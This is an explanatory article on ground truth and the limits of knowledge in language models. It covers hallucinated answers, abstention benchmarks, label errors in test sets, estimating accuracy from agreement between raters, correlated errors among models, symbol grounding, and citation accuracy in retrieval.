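# Ground truth and knowing the limits of one's knowledge

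## What it is to lack a reliable answer

Ground truth is the record or result that people treat as correct when they check an answer, such as a civil register for a date of birth, a biopsy for a diagnosis, or the key to an exam. Knowing the limits of one's knowledge means being able to tell which questions one can answer reliably. The two are related because judging how good an answerer is requires checking its answers against ground truth. Philosophers have discussed the problem since antiquity, and it has become a practical one with chatbots, which can give false answers in the same confident tone as true ones.

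Suppose someone asks a person or a program three questions. What is the capital of France? What is Adam Kalai's birthday? What is the name of the present king of France?

A language model (a program that produces text one word at a time) can easily name a well-known capital, but few documents are likely to repeat the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give his birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn.

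All three dates are wrong, but whether an answer is wrong depends only on that answer and the fact it is about. Suppose a fourth attempt had produced the right date. That answer would have been true only by luck, since a guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, as OpenAI noted in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to the paper. There would be no reason to trust the next date from the same source any more than the first three.

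Reliability is how often a way of answering gives true answers over a stated class of questions, and luck can hide it. Someone who guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers at random can expect to get about one right, by the same method that gets the others wrong. Luck hides reliability more when there are fewer options, since a coin toss gets about half of true-or-false questions right. Conversely, someone who names 99 of 100 capitals correctly and gives Sydney for Australia has made a mistake but still has a reliable way of answering questions about capitals.

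A model's measured reliability depends heavily on how questions are grouped into classes. Language models seldom err on Einstein's birthday, which many documents repeat, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A single figure for "birthdays" would therefore mix widely repeated birthdays, on which the model is reliable, with rarely mentioned ones, on which it is close to useless. The classes also don't follow what people find hard. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

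The question about the king is different because France has no king, so no name could be correct. A perfect memory would not help, and the right response is to reject the premise. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test questions for language models, sorts the questions that call for something other than a direct answer into six groups. Some rest on a false premise, some have no agreed answer however much detail the asker adds, and some depend on personal taste. Others leave it unclear what the asker wants, and others omit a fact needed for the answer, as in the benchmark's example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. The last group concerns events more recent than the text a model learned from, and many of these questions could be answered by anyone who follows the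 news.

"Nobody can answer this" is strictly true of only some of the six. An unlisted birthday is a borderline case, because it has a definite answer that the person's family knows but that can't be found by reading. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, uses two functions to separate the two sources of trouble. One measures how answerable a question is and depends only on the question, while the other measures the model's confidence and depends on both the question and the proposed answer.

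### Knowledge and awareness of it

Plato's *Apology* (in Fowler's 1914 translation) contains a classic statement of the problem. At his trial in Athens, Socrates tells the court that to fear death is to think one knows what one does not, since people fear it as the greatest of evils when, for all anyone knows, it is the greatest of blessings. He says that if he is wiser than other men in anything, it is that he knows little about the other world and does not think he knows.

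Socrates and the men he criticises are equally ignorant about death. They differ in whether they are aware of it, and this gives two distinctions that cut across each other:

| | Aware of it | Unaware of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the answer** | Gives "Paris" and vouches for it | Could give the right answer, but hesitates or declines |
| **Does not know the answer** | Says "I don't know" about Kalai's birthday | Offers an invented date as fact |

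The scheme is old. Al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, reports an epigram by al-Khalil ibn Ahmad that describes four kinds of men, one for each cell. American defence contractors were using the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" by the late 1960s, and Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, made them famous at a press briefing in 2002. He left out the top right cell, the things people know without realising that they know them.

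In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied the scheme to language models. They collected 1,032 questions that three annotators agreed were unanswerable, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050, and 2,337 questions that Wikipedia can answer. A model did well if it expressed uncertainty about the unanswerable questions and not about the others. This measures whether a model recognises questions nobody can answer, not whether it recognises its own ignorance. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, correctly answered only about 43% of the answerable questions in the sample it received. For the rest, "I don't know" would have been a better response but would have counted as a fault in the scoring.

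A later paper, *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025), sorts questions by the share of a model's attempts that are correct, using two cut-offs. Above the upper one, the model counts as knowing the answer. Between the two, it counts as not knowing that it knows, and below the lower one, as not knowing that it does not know. This comes closer to the table, since a question's class now depends on which model is answering. But the share of correct attempts only measures whether the model has the knowledge. Judging whether it is aware of having that knowledge requires separate evidence, such as what the model does when "I don't know" is an option.

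Ignorance may also be easiest to recognize when it is complete. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline to answer a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how far to trust what it knows. The same is true of people, who usually find it hardest to judge their knowledge of subjects they have half learned.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has roughly 600 billion of them. Given some text, the function returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one).

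Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next. The procedure reduces a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is that probability. The loss grows as *p* falls. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. To produce text, the model picks a word according to its probabilities, appends it, and computes new probabilities for the next word.

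Nothing in pretraining marks a sentence as true or false. The model learns from examples of fluent text which words tend to follow others. A date tends to follow the words "Adam Kalai was born on", whether or not the right date ever appeared in the training text.

After pretraining, a model can continue documents but is not yet a good assistant, so developers train it further. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune the model on example requests paired with good responses. Next, people rate or compare the model's responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. More recently, developers have added a stage that rewards results a program can check, such as the final answer to a math problem. At each of these stages, someone has to decide how much to favor "I don't know" as a response.

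### Answer, confidence, abstention, hallucination

An answer is a response definite enough for a checker to mark right or wrong. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer in three wordings, an example from Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2024). A mechanical checker can fail to recognize that they are the same. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a response that doesn't exactly match the reference list may be a valid answer that the list omits, so the ground truth itself can be at fault.

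Confidence is the probability a system gives to its own answer being correct. A person or a chatbot can state it ("I'm 70% sure"), and researchers can estimate it from the numbers inside a program. It differs from the probability of the next word. When asked for the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" a low probability as the first word of its reply because "It's" and "The" are also good openings, even if it gives a high probability to Paris being the correct answer. An assured tone isn't confidence in this sense either, because it doesn't specify a probability.

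Abstention is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Wen and colleagues treat it as a spectrum that includes partial abstention, as when a model says it has no answer and then guesses. They also count refusals of harmful requests, but those are a separate subject, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still have a reliable answer. Asking the dog owner for the dog's weight does count as abstention, because it withholds a dose until there is enough information to give one.

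A plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked where the letters came from. A spelling mistake is an error but not a hallucination. A correct guess at someone's birthday is not a hallucination either, although it arises in the same way as a wrong guess, so a count of hallucinations slightly understates how much a model guesses.

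Some false statements don't come from guessing. Models also repeat common human misconceptions, and they can contradict a document the user has just supplied. Asking the same question several times can expose a guess, as it did when Kalai's birthday came out differently on each attempt, but a misconception may come out the same way every time.

### Five candidate requirements

An answerer might need five things to notice, before anyone corrects it, that it is in the bottom right cell of the table. Any of these requirements might prove unnecessary or impossible to meet in full, and all five together might not be enough.

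1. **A standard of correctness.** Something other than the answerer's own opinion has to settle whether an answer is right.

2. **A record of past answers checked against that standard.** Without one, the answerer has no figure for its reliability on any class of questions, though a person who has never learned a word of Māori seems to manage without.

3. **A present signal that varies with correctness.** Something available at the moment of answering, such as a feeling of hesitation or disagreement between repeated attempts, has to differ between right answers and wrong ones.

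4. **A rule that weighs error against silence.** If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and an abstention earns nothing, an answer with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, and answering pays only when *p* is above 75%.

5. **Reason to think the present question resembles those already checked.** Rudner and Toner give the case of a self-driving car that learned on San Francisco's roads and then meets snow in Boston, where its good record is weak evidence; the technical name for such a difference is distribution shift.

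## Ground truth and its errors

Someone has to produce the ground truth that people check answers against, and they can get it wrong.

### From aerial photographs to labelled data

The oldest known use of "ground truth" is in an 1833 poem by Henry Ellison, where it means a fundamental truth. The sense used for checking answers came from remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface with instruments on aircraft and satellites. *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term* (Woodhouse, 2021) traced it to military reconnaissance. The term appears in CIA papers from early 1964. In one of them, the ground truth for a flight over a target includes hourly weather reports for the previous 24 hours, flash photographs and airport logs. Analysts could use such records to check whether they had interpreted the aerial images correctly.

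Civilian scientists were using the term "ground truth" by 1965. In 1972 Roger Hoffer wrote in a NASA report that it had fallen into disfavour, partly because mistakes in collecting data had sometimes made the "ground truth" false. He preferred "surface observations". Woodhouse would also like to drop the term. He considers it a colloquial name for an accepted reference value, which is a value from a method that people think is much less uncertain than the one being tested. He makes an exception for clear-cut categories, such as whether a crop is wheat, which someone standing in the field can see.

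In machine learning, ground truth usually means labels, the answers that developers attach to examples so that they can train a program on some and score it on others. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of a hiring tool, for which each candidate in the data is labeled "good candidate" or "not a good candidate". These labels record somebody's opinion, because nobody can verify that a candidate is good by direct inspection, whereas a soldier could verify that a shape in a photograph was a tank by going to see the object itself.

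The truth, the result of the reference standard and the label can differ. For a lump in a breast, the truth is whether the tissue is cancerous. The reference standard is the method doctors accept as settling the matter, such as a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample under a microscope. The label is the word "benign" or "malignant" in a data file. The needle can miss the tumour, so the biopsy result may be wrong. The label may differ from both, because somebody typed the wrong word, or because nobody did a biopsy and the file holds a radiologist's opinion instead.

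### What can serve as ground truth

A measurement gives the value of a quantity where and when it was taken, but people often want the value somewhere else or over a larger area. Woodhouse describes a study in Greenland in which Ryan and colleagues compared satellite measurements of albedo (the share of sunlight a surface reflects) with those from weather stations on the ice. A station's sensor covers at most 346 square metres, while one pixel of the satellite image covers about 214,000. The researchers flew a drone over the area in between and found that the stations overestimated the albedo of the whole pixel by up to 10%. The stations' sensors worked well, but the patch of ice they measured was unrepresentative. Scientists who had treated the station measurements as ground truth had been blaming the satellite for the difference.

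An official record shows what an institution wrote down. For a birthday, the record is usually correct, but if a clerk enters the wrong day, every passport and database that copies the register will repeat the mistake, so their agreement is not evidence that the date is right. Records also go out of date, as when a country moves its capital.

Later outcomes show whether forecasts and many diagnoses were right, but they can take a long time to arrive. In the field study *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021), a radiologist points out that it takes at least a year to learn whether a negative breast scan missed a cancer. Some outcomes never become known. A patient who doesn't come back may have been diagnosed correctly and treated successfully, may have recovered despite a wrong diagnosis, or may have got worse and gone elsewhere.

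When no better reference is available, people ask experts to label the data. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (Foody, 2024) collects figures on how often experts agree when they label the same satellite images. Average agreement was 78% for ponded water on ice shelves and 71% for slush. In a patchy part of Amazonia, agreement was 86% overall, but it ranged from 92.1% for primary forest to 48.8% for forest that had regrown after clearing. These rates show how much harder some classes are to label than others, but they don't measure how often the experts were right, because experts can agree on the same wrong label.

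Mathematics has a stricter standard, a proof that a computer checks step by step, but few everyday questions come in a form that allows such a proof.

### Errors in well-known test sets

Researchers compare models by scoring them on shared test sets, and they long treated the labels as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors in ten of the most popular image, text and audio test sets. For each set, they estimated the number of wrong labels from a model's predictions on examples it had not trained on. They flagged that many examples, choosing those where the model's probability for another label most exceeded its probability for the given one. They then showed flagged examples to five paid workers each and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it.

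About half of the flagged labels were wrong. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a set were wrong, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the labels that the method had not flagged.

In ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels. For 1,428 of these, most workers chose the model's suggested label. For another 597, most said both the old and suggested labels fit the picture. For the rest, they favoured neither label or reached no majority. So about half of the errors had no agreed single replacement label.

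Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked on ImageNet as a whole. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. The larger models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes, which counted as correct under the original labels. According to Northcutt and colleagues, the small model ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the prevalence of mislabelled images rose by just 6%.

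Errors in the key can lower or raise a program's measured accuracy. Suppose a program answers yes/no questions with accuracy *a* and the key is right with probability *r*. The program matches the key when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, its measured accuracy is *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). A program with a true accuracy of 85% scores 81.5% against a key that is 95% correct, and a perfect program scores 95%. But if the key's errors all fall on questions that the program also gets wrong, the 85% program scores 90%. Foody found both effects when he simulated the mapping of water from satellite images. In one case, the program found 85% of the water but appeared to find nearly 89% because the key shared some of its errors. He expects such shared errors when people make the key by a process similar to the program's, such as interpreting sharper images of the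 same place.

Errors in the answer key matter more as programs improve. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, the comparison hardly changes when the best program scores 60%. But when several programs score 96%, those errors may account for much of the remaining 4%.

Recent benchmarks for language models have had the same problem, sometimes on a larger scale. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix bugs in real open-source software, and its ground truth is a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after trying to remove bad tasks from an earlier version, but stopped recommending it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions.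 The leading models could also reproduce the original human repairs, which suggests that they had seen those repairs in training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark, using a pipeline that reviewed models' attempts and failures to flag likely flaws. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the audit found about 30% of the tasks to be flawed. The tasks came from real software projects, and some were too strict, too vague or misleading as tests of a model. If about 70% of the tasks were sound, a pass rate of 80.3% means that models were also passing many flawed ones, so flawed tasks can raise a model's score as well as lower it.

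The error rate an audit finds depends on which entries it checks. *VL-DocIR* (2026), which tests how well programs find the relevant pages in long documents, had people check 800 entries from every type of question and source. They found problems in 54 of them (6.75%), and the rate was 11.5% among entries that drew on several documents. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects the answer key of a similar benchmark, but it searched for errors only among questions that one system had answered confidently and got no points for. This finds errors efficiently but leaves the error rate of the whole key unknown. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* also left the key unchanged in roughly 95 further cases where a capable system disagreed with it but the key could not be proved wrong.

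### Experts' labels and experts' practice

Even a label that exactly matches what a qualified expert wrote can be a poor guide to what experts do. Lebovitz and colleagues spent eleven months of 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital. They followed 23 managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists, sat in on 31 meetings about AI tools and held 22 interviews. The managers evaluated five tools: one estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand, one outlined brain tumours, one sorted chest X-rays by urgency, and two looked for breast cancer, in mammograms and in ultrasound images.

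The developers had reported impressive results, mostly as an AUC. For a diagnostic tool, this is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1. The bone age tool had an AUC of 0.989 and the mammogram tool 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than radiologists. But when the managers tried the tools on their own hospital's cases, all five disappointed them. The brain tumour tool, for example, marked irrelevant tissue and missed important parts of the tumour.

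The managers looked for an explanation in the labels. For bone age, the developers had averaged the readings of three paediatric radiologists. For chest X-rays, they had used the diagnoses of four radiologists with four to 28 years of experience. These labels recorded the experts' conclusions but not how they reached them. In the study behind the mammogram tool, the readers saw only the current image, so that they would have the same information as the program. Radiologists normally compare the current image with earlier ones, and failing to do so counts as malpractice. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and did not use clinical information that the hospital's doctors considered very important.

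Then the managers began to doubt their own standard. Radiologists use different atlases to judge bone age and disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings. Several accepted ways of outlining a brain tumour gave different results. One manager admitted to having no idea how good the experts were.

The trials therefore don't prove that the tools were inaccurate. The hospital had checked the bone age tool against two of its own radiologists and the brain tumour tool against one. For mammograms, the developers had used biopsy results, while the hospital relied mostly on a single radiologist's reading, which is a weaker standard. When the tool and the radiologist disagreed, either could have been wrong. The study does establish that a high score against expert labels measures agreement with particular experts who had particular information, and that this agreement may not carry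 over to another hospital. The managers went on exploring three of the tools anyway. They kept the brain tumour tool because they thought their existing way of measuring tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it.

### Estimating accuracy without ground truth

When several raters have answered the same questions and there is no ground truth, how often they agree is still evidence about how accurate they are, because raters who are usually right will usually agree.

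*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a way to estimate raters' error rates when the correct ratings are unknown. In its example, five anaesthetists rated how fit 45 patients were for anaesthesia. The method starts with a provisional consensus about each patient and estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their ratings with it. It then forms a new consensus that gives more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

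Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two medical tests without knowing who is sick, by giving both tests to two groups of people with different rates of disease. Each person has one of four combinations of results. The four proportions in a group add up to one, so each group provides three independent numbers, for a total of six. This matches the number of unknowns: each test's accuracy on sick people, each test's accuracy on healthy people, and the rate of disease in each group. The method requires each test to be equally accurate in both groups, and the two tests to err independently once a person's true condition is fixed.

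Three raters who answer yes/no questions make a simpler case. Assume that each rater is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, and that their errors are independent. Two raters with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). Now write *e* = 2*a* − 1 for each rater, so that *e* is 0 for someone tossing a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. Substituting this into the formula gives

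2 × agreement − 1 = *e*₁*e*₂.

Say that Ann and Ben agree on 74% of the questions, Ann and Cal on 66%, and Ben and Cal on 62%. The products are then 0.48 for Ann and Ben, 0.32 for Ann and Cal, and 0.24 for Ben and Cal. Multiplying Ann's two products and dividing by the remaining one leaves the square of her *e*:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So Ann's *e* is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. Ben's *e* is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, for an accuracy of 80%, and Cal's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, for an accuracy of 70%. We can calculate all this without looking up any answers. Two raters would not have been enough, because they give only one equation for two unknowns.

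The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. In that case Ann, Ben and Cal are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and they agree as often as before. Agreement rates alone therefore can't distinguish three good raters from three who tend to answer backwards. Choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that the raters beat chance, or at least knowing that one of them does, which fixes the sign for the others.

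Independence is a more dangerous assumption. Suppose Ben copies Cal, who is right 70% of the time, while Ann works alone and is right 90% of the time. Ben and Cal agree on every question, and each agrees with Ann on 66%. The products are 1, 0.32 and 0.32, so the square of Ben's *e* is 1 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 1. The method gives Ben and Cal an accuracy of 100% and Ann, the best of the three, an accuracy of 66%.

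With three raters, nobody can detect the copying from the agreement rates alone, because three equations can fit three unknowns exactly even when the assumptions are false. A fourth rater helps, since four raters have six agreement rates for only four unknowns, and copying by two of them will usually make the six rates inconsistent. But if all four learned the same falsehood from the same textbook, their agreement rates may be perfectly consistent. The method then measures how closely each rater's answers match the textbook. To find out whether the textbook is right, someone has to check some of the answers another way, and that check can also be wrong.

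### Shared errors among language models

Language models are raters of this kind, since they learn from much the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions and how 349 models answered another 12,032. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both got wrong. In the first set, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

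Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because a tempting wrong option attracts them for the same reason it attracts students, whether or not the models have anything else in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for the fact that some wrong answers are common across models. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and, for each pair, used the other 36 to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each question's wrong answers. Their score for shared errors is 0 when a pair gives the same wrong answer as often as this estimate predicts, and 1 when it does so as often as possible. They also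 measured how alike two models' writing was by how much space a compression program saves when it compresses their texts together. The average score was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. On this stricter measure, pairs still shared more errors than predicted, but the excess was modest, and it was roughly half as large for the least similar pairs.

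Errors can be much more strongly correlated among the best models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better, and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. On 400 pairs of responses, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers calculated the equivalent number of independent judges as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models *ρ* was 0.56, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models were equivalent to about 3.5. Adding small models to large ones gave more independent evidence than adding more large ones, because small and large models made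 different mistakes.

Somewhat older models show a similar pattern in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

These correlations limit how accurate a vote can be. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if equally accurate models have correlated errors, the error rate of a majority vote has a floor, however many models vote. In its mathematical model, the floor is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*) / √*ρ*), where *α* is each model's accuracy, *ρ* is the correlation between the hidden variables that decide whether a model errs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80%, the floor is zero if there is no correlation and about 12% if the correlation is 0.5.

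On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it. A plain vote counts the weakest model's answer as much as the strongest model's. The three leading judges tested by Hossain and colleagues were closer in ability, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time, about one percentage point above their average.

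Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed the same 17, while the correlations between pairs predicted about eight such problems. Seventeen is a small count, and the answer key may be wrong for some of these problems, in which case correct answers would have been marked as failures.

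Disagreement between models can reveal an error, but not one they share. Shared errors are especially harmful when one model's answers serve as the ground truth for another's. Kim and colleagues used several models as judges in this way and compared the resulting scores with those from the real answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

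## Tying a claim to evidence

Asking another model is unlikely to reveal a mistake that several models share, so somebody has to compare the claim with outside evidence. Engineers call this grounding a claim. Philosophers use "grounding" to mean the connection between words and the things they stand for. A system can have either kind without the other.

### How words come to stand for things

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could have a meaning of their own, beyond what people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. His example is a learner who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains characters using other characters, so the learner could memorise the whole book without finding out that one of the words stands for horses.

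*Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) describes the difficulty as a circle. Looking up a word leads to more words, and looking those up eventually leads back to the first. So some words must get their meaning another way, probably through the senses and handling things. Other words can then be learned from definitions. Someone who knows what horses and stripes are can learn "zebra" from a dictionary. Harnad's solution, according to *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024), was to add two kinds of representation that are not symbols. One preserves how a thing looks or sounds, and the other picks out the features that all members of a category share.

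Harnad built on John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book so well that people outside the room mistake his written replies for a fluent speaker's. Searle wanted to show that the man does not understand the conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad's question was narrower. He asked whether the symbols mean anything, whatever understanding turns out to be, and only about programs that work with explicit symbols and rules. Terry Winograd built one such program, SHRDLU, at MIT in 1968. It could obey an instruction to pick up a big red block in a simulated world because hand-written rules tied the words to simulated objects.

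A language model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so "horse" ends up near "pony". The vectors record a great deal about how people use words. But the closeness of "horse" to "pony" is a relation between two words, and a model might get all such relations right without anything connecting the words to actual animals. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) takes the sceptical view that text is as ungrounded as any other set of symbols.

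Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models trained only on text can still refer to things. They hold that reference depends on history, which must include the right chain of causes between the world and the model's internal states. For example, the people who wrote the training text had seen horses, and what they wrote depends on what horses are like. Coelho Mollo and Millière put particular weight on later training with human feedback. A rater can mark down a fluent answer because it is false, so the training depends on what is true as well as on which words usually follow which. They also argue that a system needs neither images nor a body to refer, and that having them would not guarantee reference.

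The question is whether a causal chain that runs entirely through other people's words is enough for reference. Ordinary speech gives some support to the idea that it is, since people today can talk about Socrates even though they know of him only through texts. A defender of Harnad can reply that these people already know from experience what a man or a trial is, whereas a model has no such experience. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different objection, asking what successful reference is worth if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that it is, and they say explicitly that they do not credit models with any conception of truth or falsity.

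If they are right about reference, "Adam Kalai" referred to Adam Kalai when DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July as his birthday, and this is why the answer was false. If the name had referred to nobody, there would have been no birthday to get wrong. Reference lets a claim be true or false, but it doesn't give the system access to a birth register or any other way to find out which it is. Conversely, a proof checker can tell a valid proof from an invalid one even though it applies rules to symbols much as the man in Searle's room does.

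### Looking things up

The most common way to give a language model evidence is retrieval, in which a program finds documents and adds parts of them to the model's input. Retrieval usually takes four steps, and each can go wrong.

The program first turns the question into search queries. The search may miss the right document because its wording differs from the query's, or return one about another person with the same name. Documents are often too long to use whole, so the program cuts them into blocks and keeps those that seem closest to the question. The sentence that matters may be in a block the program discards, or in a footnote or table it never extracts.

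The model then writes an answer from the selected passages. This works only if the passages contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (2024), a study of retrieval systems, calls this condition sufficient context. A passage can be relevant without being sufficient. For example, a page about Kalai's research may not give his birthday, in which case the program should search again or the model should abstain. If the model fills the gap from what it learned in training, its answer can look just like one taken from the page.

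Finally, the model cites its sources, but a cited document may not exist or may not contain the claim. Even a correct citation can point to an unreliable document. An article in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which Weikuan Gu's team at the University of Tennessee asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. A reader who checked that those papers existed and matched the answers would have found nothing wrong.

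### A real source and a supporting source

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, measured separately how often models cite sources that don't exist and how often they cite real sources that don't support the claim. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each about legal cases, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Another model generated two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models being tested had to cite a source for every factual claim, except in programming, where citations are rare.

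To check the answers, Fan and colleagues built a retrieval system that extracted individual claims, searched for each cited source in up to five rounds, and opened full web pages and PDFs. It kept about 1,500 words of the most relevant text, and a model used that text to judge whether the source existed as described and whether it supported the claim. An older method relied on the short extracts shown in search results, so it could mark a true claim as unsupported when the supporting passage was further down the page.

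In one example, a model cited the test set SimpleQA and correctly described it as a collection of hard factual questions, but wrongly added that it covers time-sensitive knowledge. Its designers required answers that do not change over time. Checking that SimpleQA exists would not have revealed the mistake.

Averaged over the four fields, web search cut the rate of faulty answers from 53.8% to 38.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, and from 60.0% to 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For the questions about research, Fan and colleagues also reported how often the source itself was missing or wrongly described. Subtracting that figure from the total leaves the share of claims that cite a real source which does not support them:

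| Research questions | Source missing or misdescribed | Real source, claim unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search eliminated most of the invented sources for both models. With search, Opus 4.5's real sources failed to support the claim half as often, but GPT-5.2's failed about as often as before. Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias. Opus 4.5 may therefore have done better partly because it chose sources it could read.

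Search did not help everywhere. With it, GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

Fan and colleagues call a claim hallucinated if its source is faulty or does not support it, so some claims counted in these rates may be true. Their checker may also have missed support outside the 1,500 words it kept. On about 120 claims that two graduate students had labelled, the checker matched their consensus 97.0% of the time on whether the source was correct, but only 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other about support 92.5% of the time. The finding about invented sources is therefore more reliable than the one about unsupported claims. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 and may do better.

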